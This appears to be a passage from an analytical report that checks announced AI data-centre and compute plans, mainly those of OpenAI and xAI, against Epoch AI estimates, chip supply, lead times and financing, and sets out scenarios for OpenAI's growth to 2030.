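The date is also a judgement. A stormwater permit lists construction as finishing at the end of 2027, and Epoch AI added a year because of the state of the site. IT power is probably the most reliable of the three projected values.

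### What the directory misses

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the directory covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* gives 26% for the end of March 2026, and its *AI data centers* gives 44% for September. Much of this increase comes from adding sites that already existed, so growth in the directory's total doesn't measure how fast companies are building.

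The directory may miss many sites below 100 MW. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems likely, so most of its coverage is limited to the next two or three years, and it can't yet be used to check a capacity target for 2030.

Satellite images also don't show who uses a site. Colossus 1 looked almost the same in June 2026 as in February, apart from some new solar panels, even though Anthropic had rented all of it in between. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records the new tenant only because Anthropic announced the deal. The larger Colossus 2 nearby has at least three users, and images of it don't show how they divide the chips.

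An observer looking from above can't see the chips inside a data centre or tell whether the site is training models or serving users. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, doesn't even have visible external cooling equipment, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on filings, chip efficiency and other organisations' reports.

For these reasons, adding up the sites known to serve a developer gives only part of its fleet. Abilene's 824 MW is less than half of the 1.9 GW OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Developers often keep their arrangements for individual sites secret.

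### What happened to OpenAI's projects

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched the Stargate project in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025) describes it as 10 GW of computing infrastructure, expected to cost $500 billion over four years. By July, a deal with Oracle had raised the capacity under development to over 5 GW, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*.

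In September the partners announced five more sites. Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites* reports a new total of nearly 7 GW, including Abilene and existing CoreWeave projects. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reports 7 GW for the five new sites alone. A forecaster who added Abilene to the Axios figure would probably count it twice.

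The table compares OpenAI's and xAI's main announcements with the latest known state of each project.

| Announcement | Date announced | Latest known state | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate: $500 billion over four years | January 2025 | one of seven US sites operating, at a capital cost of about $31 billion | none yet; due January 2029 |
| OpenAI: 10 GW in the US by 2029 | January 2025 | declared met in April 2026 on contracted capacity | redefinition |
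| Abilene: possible 600 MW expansion | September 2025 | OpenAI withdrew and chose other locations | substitution |
| Milam and Lordstown: 1.5 GW by 2027 | September 2025 | Milam projected for the end of 2028, Lordstown without a date | delay |
| OpenAI's UK project | before April 2026 | paused | delay of unknown length |
| OpenAI's Norway project | before April 2026 | dropped | cancellation |
| Georgia: 3.2 GW of reserved power, 2028–2032 | July 2026 | early stage | addition |
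| Pike County, Ohio: 8 GW of IT power, 2028–2032 | August 2026 | early stage | addition |
| Colossus 2: 1 GW operational | January 2026 | 946 MW of IT power in June 2026 | delay |
| Colossus 2: 1.5 GW in April 2026 | January 2026 | 1,246 MW of IT power in November 2026 | delay |

Twenty-two months into Stargate's 48-month schedule, Abilene's capital cost is about 6% of the project's $500 billion. That share excludes money already spent at unfinished sites. Converge Digest reported that Stargate would reach $500 billion by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". That total can only have referred to commitments, since the partners had barely finished their first building.

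OpenAI used the same looser measure when it declared its 10 GW goal met. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that Amazon accounted for 2 GW of the capacity contracted in the previous 90 days. Oracle and SoftBank were to own the hardware at all seven Stargate sites, so Amazon's share must come from elsewhere. Most of the capacity OpenAI counted was not yet running, so OpenAI had not delivered the 10 GW three years early.

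The Abilene expansion shows why a cancelled site doesn't always reduce compute. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) described a "potential" 600 MW expansion near the campus. OpenAI later decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI may therefore not lose any capacity, and the world's planned compute probably didn't fall. But if OpenAI's replacement site opens later than the expansion would have, the change delays the growth of its compute.

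OpenAI paused the UK project because of high energy costs, according to The Decoder. Converge Digest reported that the site in Lordstown, Ohio, would come online in 2026, but in April Epoch AI saw no large-scale data centre construction there. The town has since banned future data centres.

OpenAI has added much more planned capacity than it is known to have dropped. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 800 MW due in 2028 and construction continuing until 2032. The 10 GW in the title refers to energy infrastructure. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts the IT power at 8 GW and reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing only the first 4.25 GW for now.

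If SB Energy adds capacity evenly from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032, the Ohio campus will have about 4.4 GW at the end of 2030. Only a little over half of the site's planned capacity would then count towards OpenAI's 30 GW target. Neither this campus nor the Georgia site can make up for a shortfall in 2027.

### xAI's targets for Colossus 2

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has missed some of its targets by a wide margin while building faster than its competitors. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling.

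Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 239 MW of IT power in January and 490 MW in April, which is 24% and 33% of what Musk had announced for those months. If Musk meant facility power, the shares rise to about 33% and 46%, assuming a PUE of 1.4. By June the site had 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects it to pass 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months later than Musk announced.

Even so, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power less than 16 months after land clearing began, compared with the median of 2 to 2.5 years. A project can miss its target because the date was too ambitious, not only because construction was slow.

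Musk has since set a much larger target. Live Trading News' *SpaceX* quotes him as expecting to end 2027 "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts", which means more than 7.5 GW. According to the same article, SpaceX reported 1.4 GW in June 2026 and 0.4 GW a year earlier. To meet the target, it would need to add at least 6 GW in 18 months, after adding 1 GW in the previous 12. Given how Colossus 2 turned out, SpaceX will probably have well under 7.5 GW by then.

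The article also lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as having 1,632 MW "live", but Epoch AI gives that number as the capacity projected for 2028. The directory shows projected and current values side by side, so they are easy to confuse in a secondhand account.

### Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 Dean projected the world's AI compute, the fleet of a leading AI company and the purchases of the big chip owners. The table compares his numbers with later estimates, using OpenAI as the leading company, as he did. OpenAI's average fleet is calculated from Epoch AI's year-end estimates, and the 2026 value assumes the fleet quadruples during the year.

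| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | very roughly 34 million |
| Leading company's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million |
| Leading company's average fleet, 2026 | 4 million H100e | about 3.8 million |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
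| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion or more |
| xAI's additions, 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | about 0.45 million |

Dean's projections for OpenAI were very close. The 2025 values are a weak test because he published them three months into the year, and his compute costs come from one of two tables that differ slightly. The 2026 values are a better test, although Epoch AI's estimates for that year are not final.

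World compute at the end of 2026 is much less certain. It was 20.2 million H100e at the end of March, so reaching 40 million by December would require growth of about 2.5x a year, slightly above Dean's 2.25x. The 34 million in the table assumes that the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's directory averages 1 million H100e per GW and makes up 46% of the world's compute. The interval for that share alone gives a range of 20 to 52 million, which is too wide to confirm or reject the forecast.

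Dean's largest error concerned xAI. He converted an announced $30 billion of planned server spending to 1.3 million H100e. The two Memphis sites together had only about 550,000 at the end of 2025, and at least 100,000 of those were there a year earlier. The error hardly affected his estimates for the world and for OpenAI because they didn't depend much on this number, but a similar error would directly affect a forecast built from a single company's announcement.

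### Can forecasters calculate a delivery rate?

Colossus 2's delivery rate is easy to calculate because Musk gave an amount, a date and a named site. OpenAI's largest targets are for 2027 or later, so they have no delivery rate yet. OpenAI's whole fleet can be compared with its expectations only for the end of 2025. OpenAI had expected 2.4 GW by then and disclosed 1.9 GW, a delivery rate of 79%. The rate would be close to 100% if the 2.4 GW was facility power and the 1.9 GW was IT power.

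A better test uses a list of sites fixed in advance, so that nobody can leave out the failures later. Epoch AI published such a list in November 2025, forecasting that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. Each site's current status is given below, with IT power converted to facility power using a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 where necessary.

| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | What happened |
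|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January | passed by October, exact month unclear |
| Colossus 2 | February | passed between April and June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March | about 0.8–0.9 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May | about 0.8–0.95 GW in late November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | passed around 1 November, by Epoch AI's estimate |

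At least four of the five data centers missed their expected month, but three had passed 1 GW by the end of November and none had been abandoned. Colossus 2 was two to four months late, and Abilene was about four months late. Prometheus may have been delayed the most. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported in January that it would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now projects that it will be completed in the third quarter of 2028, with 1,022 MW of IT power.

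These results probably overstate how reliable announcements are, because all five sites were already well under construction. Projects that fail earlier often leave little record, since companies have less reason to publicise a dropped site than a new one. Epoch AI also doesn't add planned sites to its directory if they seem unlikely to be finished. A delivery rate calculated from the directory would therefore miss many cancellations.

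A list of every announced project would have the opposite problem. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", projects that request electricity without firm construction plans. Developers may also request power in several places for one project, so most of the requests will fail even if the project succeeds. Some AI capacity also comes online without an early announcement. Prometheus, for example, began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta converted it to AI only in 2025.

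Press articles have claimed that about half of planned US data centres are delayed or cancelled. That share is of little use for projecting compute without the list of projects behind it. By the same standard, at least four of Epoch AI's five sites were delayed, although most passed 1 GW within the year. A project count gives a small building the same weight as a gigawatt campus, and a "cancelled" site may reopen under another tenant, as happened at Abilene.

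Delays seem much more common than cancellations among sites under construction, so shifting the whole path later is more realistic than cutting every target by a fixed percentage. The effect of a delay depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If OpenAI plans to grow 2.5x a year to 12 GW at the end of 2027, a four-month delay would leave it with 8.8 GW on that date, or 74% of the target. At the 1.36x annual growth its plans imply after 2027, the same delay would leave it with 27 GW of the 30 GW planned for the end of 2030, or 90%.

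## Company-wide spending and world chip supply as checks on plans

Google and Meta publish their capital spending, but neither has stated a capacity target for its AI lab, so a forecaster has to start from the chips the parent company owns and estimate how many the lab uses. The world's chip supply, measured by total sales, also limits how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic can obtain.

### From the parent's chips to the laboratory's

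In May 2026 Epoch AI guessed that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each used roughly half of its parent company's compute. In September it replaced that guess with a model. The table gives the model's medians for the end of 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.98 million H100e | 2.31 million H100e |
| Share in operation | 69% | 74% |
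| Laboratory's share of operating chips | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Chips rented from others | not included | 0.09 million H100e |
| Laboratory's fleet | 1.58 million H100e (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million H100e (0.61–1.64) |

For Google, the best clue is a remark by its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. Google expects just over half in 2026. DeepMind's models also use part of the cloud half, because Google Cloud runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

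DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%.

The 35% is DeepMind's share of the cloud half. Epoch AI thinks Gemini's business customers needed less than 1 million H100e, since Anthropic probably sold more to businesses and ran all its inference on less than that. The 57% is DeepMind's share of the internal half, where it competes for compute with advertising, search and maps. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of central expenses in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's.

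This split is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, about a tenth would be left for consumer Gemini and everything else Google runs internally.

Meta's AI laboratory shares the company's chips mainly with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Industry commentators said in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta then began hiring heavily for the laboratory and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute", so its share may have risen by December.

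Meta also rents chips, but few of them had arrived by the end of 2025. Its publicly reported cloud deals would cost $7–8 billion a year once all the chips are delivered. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of its revenue and no other customer for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the eventual annual rate under their contract.

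The top of the interval is 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's laboratory, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI. Better chip counts would narrow the first two intervals only a little, because the largest unknown is how the companies allocate compute internally. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

Growth is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that DeepMind's fleet grew 3.8x in 2025 and the fleet of Meta's lab grew 4.0x. But Google didn't disclose its cloud share for 2024, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of DeepMind's share that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

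### Why capital spending is a weak guide to a laboratory's growth

In July 2026 Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). This increase of about 8% doesn't justify raising a forecast of DeepMind's compute by the same percentage, because much of the extra capacity may go to Google Cloud's customers. Google Cloud's revenue had risen 82% in a year and its backlog had nearly quadrupled. Those customers include DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, whose demand SemiAnalysis put at no less than 1 million TPUs in 2025.

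Capital spending pays for more than chips. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) reports that the largest US cloud companies (hyperscalers) spent $121 billion in one quarter, with about 40% going to data centres and networking. Higher prices can also raise spending without adding compute. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) reports that shortages, especially of memory, forced the hyperscalers to raise their spending plans in early 2026.

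Rented compute does not appear in the parent company's capital spending. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at around 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Google also does not keep all of its TPUs in its own fleet. Tunguz quotes Ashkenazi as telling investors that Google delivered TPU systems to customers' data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026.

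A laboratory's compute depends as much on its share of the company's fleet as on the size of that fleet. If Google's operating fleet grows 2.5x in a year and DeepMind's share falls from 46% to 35%, DeepMind's compute grows 1.9x. If the share rises to 60% instead, it grows 3.3x. Both 35% and 60% are within Epoch AI's interval for 2025. Capital spending is more useful as evidence about world chip supply, which doesn't depend on which division gets the chips.

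### The leaders' share of world compute

Epoch AI estimates the world's total chip supply from chipmakers' revenue and prices. The table compares three developers' fleets with the 12 to 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. The fleet sizes are the medians from Epoch AI's September estimates.

| Developer | Fleet (million H100e) | Share if 16 million were operating | Share if 12 million were operating |
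|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| Together | 3.55 | 22% | 30% |

The five largest developers, including DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, had about 38% of the world's operating compute if chips took one quarter to install. If installation took two quarters, Google and Meta also had fewer chips running, and the five developers' share was about 47%. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, recommender systems, and work on images, biology and robotics.

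Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers can rent much of that compute, but some of the world total is unavailable to American developers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. GSFM puts the American share at 93%, perhaps because it counts only large data centres.

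### How quickly the leaders could use up the rest

A developer that grows faster than the world gains share every year:

Share after *t* years = starting share × (developer's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)^*t*.

In May Epoch AI gave an example in which two leading developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. It would pass 100% after about five and a half years, so by then the developers' growth must slow or world production must speed up.

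World compute capacity has since grown more slowly than in that example, by 2.6x in a year according to a November report from Epoch AI. At 2.6x instead of 3x, the two developers would double their share in 1.6 years and reach 80% in 3.2. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x over the same year, because Epoch AI's measure of it also counts improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

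The same approach can test OpenAI's target for 2027. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales by the main vendors totaling 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If that growth continues, vendors will have sold about 136 million H100e by the end of 2027. About 108 million of those will be operating by then, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation.

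If OpenAI has 12 GW by then, its fleet will be about 14 million H100e with GB200 chips in all the new capacity, or 20 million if that capacity averages 1.8 million H100e per GW. Its share of world compute would be 13–19%, compared with 11% at the end of 2025, assuming the same delay. Even if Anthropic had an equally large fleet, the two would together use 26–37%. World chip supply therefore doesn't rule out OpenAI's 2027 target if production stays on trend, but this conclusion doesn't extend to quadrupling every year until 2030.

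### Longer lead times

Even if total supply is sufficient, it can arrive too late. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that developers' compute would soon grow more slowly because each increase in scale takes longer to build than the last. The table shows the investment levels at which they expected new constraints to appear.

| One developer's investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
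|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs | about half a year |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Their argument also depends on how investors behave. The return on a thousandfold increase in compute is so uncertain that investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. If each stage takes longer, investors wait longer for that evidence.

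Edelman and Ho's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale, though near the end of the essay they give eight months and say it could be only four. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays would postpone it to about 2035. The largest training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because developers could shift compute to them from other uses.

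So far the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to grow about 3.1x in 2026, faster than the 2.2x in the essay. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. At $38 billion per GW, OpenAI's 30 GW target for 2030 would cost about $1.1 trillion to build, so its plan matches the trend without the delays.

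The individual lead times have held up better. Anthropic's 12 to 18 months for booking capacity and the typical 2 to 2.5 years for a 1 GW site both fit the table. The weaker assumption was that investors would wait between stages. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments by November 2026 and had spent about $22 billion on compute in the previous twelve months. A developer that orders its next data centres before the last ones open can keep growing despite a two-year lead time. But it commits the money before it knows the return, which is the risk Edelman and Ho expected investors to avoid.

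Developers can shorten the wait with deals like Anthropic's for Colossus 1, but only while others hold a large share of the world's compute. Once the leaders use most of it, they will depend on new chip factories, which have the longest lead times in the table. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that Edelman and Ho expected the slowdown too early, but doesn't rule out one at the end of the decade.

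### Memory, packaging and power

Memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than processors did. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced processor dies, but around 90% of its high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging capacity that joins memory to processors. Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024, and memory was the tighter limit through 2025.

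AI chip designers could, in principle, outbid phone makers for more processor production, but they would gain very little high-bandwidth memory by outbidding other buyers. Making more AI chips therefore requires more memory factories, or at least more equipment in existing ones. Memory's share of chip component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

New capacity is still growing 2.5x a year. That is well below the roughly 6x of 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. The slight signs of a slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and faster chips accounted for the rest.

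In 2024 many forecasters expected electricity to be the tighter limit. Epoch AI concluded that year that power would probably be the first constraint on the size of training runs by 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. It projected about 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030, up from roughly 3 GW at the end of 2023. It estimated that one company might use 8 GW of that for a single run, and that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP looked feasible.

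AI data centres worldwide reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If the United States had the same share of that power as it had of chips, 72%, it already had around 22 GW, most of what the study projected for 2030. The study had relied on forecasts that total data centre capacity would grow about 15% a year. OpenAI now plans as much capacity as the study expected for the whole American AI industry.

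The study assumed that the largest company would have a third of all AI power and use 80% of that for one training run. Both shares now look too high. OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's operating compute in 2025, and final training runs use a minority of research compute. These overestimates counteract the study's underestimate of total power, so 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could still be about right.

A severe power shortage should eventually reduce chip sales. Epoch AI points out that buyers may stockpile chips they can't yet install, but not for long. Continued sales growth is therefore evidence that the industry wasn't badly short of powered buildings in the recent past, though a shortage may have only just begun. The unsold Nvidia servers that The Information reported in December 2026 could be a sign of such a shortage, but weaker demand is the more likely explanation, because rental prices were falling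 at the same time and a shortage of powered buildings would normally raise them.

### Who pays for faster growth

Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70% in 2025, and Somala finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. Together, these increases multiply new capacity by about 2.5 (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth Epoch AI observes. Somala's 49% is higher than Epoch AI's figure of 30% for the historical improvement in AI chips, partly because it also counts buyers' move to each new generation.

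If the leading developers already used most of the world's compute, they could quadruple their compute every year only if world additions quadrupled too. Spending would then have to grow about 2.7x a year, even with the 49% annual improvement in compute per dollar. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

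The hyperscalers are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing or new shares, unless their operating cash flow grew as fast.

Earlier predictions that developers would run out of money should make forecasters cautious. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) extrapolated the growth in capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On that trend, the three would have received about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of all American venture capital, and by 2030 they would have needed more than all the world's sovereign wealth funds hold. But developers found other sources of money, including the stock market and their own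 customers. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, whereas its base case in 2025 was $12 billion for all of 2027.

Supply also responds to demand, so a forecaster shouldn't treat current production as a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A customer that prepays or signs a firm order gives manufacturers a reason to expand. Broadcom has also arranged financing for its customers. It is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first part of the financing, $35 billion, was for Anthropic.

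Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* breaks the outlook down into 5 GW of chips for Anthropic in the next year, another 10 GW the year after, and more than 5 GW for OpenAI in fiscal 2028. These figures are mostly expectations. Broadcom was contractually committed to deploying only 1.3 GW for OpenAI in 2027, according to its chief executive, Hock Tan, in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in the year to its third quarter, and Tan said it might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

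More chips from Broadcom don't necessarily increase world supply, because Broadcom and Nvidia need the same kinds of memory and packaging. Until manufacturers expand memory and packaging production, some of either company's gains will come at the other's expense. By Edelman and Ho's lead times, money committed in late 2026 would increase output around the end of 2028 if spent on upgrading existing factories, and not before 2030 if spent on building new ones. Prepayment can therefore help OpenAI meet its 2030 target much more than its 2027 target.

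## Scenarios for when growth peaks, and which assumptions matter most

A forecast that compute growth will "peak" in a given year can mean that the annual growth factor is highest that year, that the most compute is added that year, or that growth ends. For OpenAI, these events may be more than five years apart, so two forecasters who agree on every yearly figure can name different peak years.

### Three different peaks

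OpenAI's growth factor has probably peaked already. Its capacity grew 3.2x in 2025, while the milestones imply 2.5x a year until the end of 2027 and 1.36x afterwards. Only 2026 is in doubt. A smooth path through the milestones reaches 6.1 GW at the end of that year, which would match the 2025 factor, while the 5 to 6 GW that analysts expected would mean growth of 2.6x to 3.2x. Whitfill and colleagues also mean the growth factor when they project a slowdown after about 2028.

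Annual additions may keep rising until 2030, because even a small growth factor adds a lot to a large fleet. If a fleet grew by a factor *g* last year, this year's addition is larger than last year's whenever

This year's growth factor > 2 − 1/*g*.

A developer can add more compute than it did the year before even if its growth factor falls. After a doubling, growth of just over 1.5x is enough, and after growth of 1.36x, 1.27x is enough. On the smooth path, OpenAI adds 5.9 GW in 2027 and 6.4 GW in 2030, although its growth factor falls from 2.0 to 1.3. The difference between those additions is small, and a 2027 total well above 12 GW would make the 2027 addition the larger one.

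OpenAI has given no date for the third peak, when its fleet stops growing. Its campuses in Ohio and Georgia are due to expand until 2032, so it evidently plans to build beyond 2030.

When growth peaks also depends on whether it is measured in gigawatts or H100e. On the smooth path, additions in gigawatts are almost flat from 2027, but additions in H100e roughly quadruple by 2030 if chips keep becoming more efficient. A fleet that has stopped growing in gigawatts can still gain H100e when its owner replaces old chips with more efficient ones.

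### Five scenarios for OpenAI

The scenarios below start from OpenAI's stated milestones and change one assumption at a time. They convert gigawatts to H100e using the trend in Epoch AI's rounded figures, which imply 0.5 million H100e per GW at the end of 2023 and 0.9 million at the end of 2025, a gain of about 1.34x a year. If that trend continues, the fleet will average 3.8 million H100e per GW at the end of 2030. The scenarios are illustrative arithmetic, and neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published them.

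Each cell gives year-end capacity in gigawatts, followed by the fleet in millions of H100e.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | 6.1 / 7 | 12 / 19 | 17.6 / 38 | 23.6 / 68 | 30 / 115 |
| One-year delay after 2027 | 6.1 / 7 | 12 / 19 | 12 / 26 | 17.6 / 50 | 23.6 / 90 |
| 70% delivery | 4.3 / 5 | 8.4 / 13 | 12.3 / 26 | 16.5 / 47 | 21 / 80 |
| Raised target | 6.1 / 7 | 12 / 19 | 19 / 41 | 28 / 80 | 40 / 153 |
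| Halt in expansion after 2027 | 6.1 / 7 | 12 / 19 | 12 / 19–26 | 12 / 19–34 | 12 / 19–46 |

In the delay scenario, everything planned for after 2027 arrives a year late, so capacity does not grow in 2028. In practice, some sites would open on time and capacity would grow somewhat that year, but the fleet would end up about the same size. In the third row, OpenAI has 70% of its planned total at every date.

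The raised target of 40 GW is a guess based on what OpenAI has done and discussed. The company went from a 10 GW commitment to a 30 GW plan in 15 months, according to its own post, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026). In July it raised its projected compute spending by 25%, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). Altman had floated 250 GW by 2033 inside the company, The Information reported in 2025. Growing at a constant rate from 1.9 GW to 250 GW at the end of 2033 would mean reaching 40 GW at the end of 2030.

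A halt would begin after 2027 because developers order most of their capacity a year or more in advance. A ban on new sites would still let OpenAI add H100e by installing better chips in its existing buildings, while a shortage of money would stop both construction and upgrades. The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that data centre hardware needs updating every three to five years. If OpenAI replaced each chip after four years, a fleet stuck at 12 GW would have about 35 million H100e in 2030. Reaching the 46 million in the table would require replacing nearly all of the fleet's chips.

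The growth factor peaks in 2025 or 2026 in every scenario. The largest addition comes in 2030 in every scenario except the halt, where it comes in 2027. The 2030 addition is much larger than any other year's only in the scenario with the raised target.

### Triggers and early signs

| Scenario | Possible trigger | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | sites open on schedule | about 9 GW running by mid-2027 |
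| One-year delay | late power connections or permits | notices of delay from suppliers; sites without cooling equipment months before opening |
| 70% delivery | cancelled sites without replacements | OpenAI drops named sites and signs no others |
| Raised target | fast revenue growth, cheap finance | firm contracts for extra capacity before 2031 |
| Halt | lost finance, state bans, a decision to slow down | a year without new contracts |

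A delay and a 70% delivery rate would both leave OpenAI with about 12 GW at the end of 2028, so it is hard to distinguish them using only the total. A forecaster has to follow named sites to see whether the missing capacity is late or will never be built.

OpenAI's New Mexico site may be delayed. In September 2026 Oracle issued a force majeure notice there, claiming that events outside its control may prevent it from meeting its obligations. According to Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*, a person familiar with the deal said trouble securing power had delayed the project by a year. Oracle told the press that the original schedule still held. ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* reports that the first phase was due in the first half of 2027 and the whole campus by the end of 2028.

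Oracle used the notice to ask for later payments, so it may be biased, but a company is unlikely to alarm its lenders without a real problem. ServerNews also reports that banks valued debt from the deal at no more than 90 cents on the dollar. Such prices are a useful early sign because they reflect doubts about a project well before its opening date.

A one-year delay in New Mexico would push the first phase into 2028, so it would affect the 2027 milestone too. If OpenAI's whole path were delayed by a year from the end of 2026, OpenAI would have about 6 GW instead of 12 GW at the end of 2027, but the same 23.6 GW in 2030.

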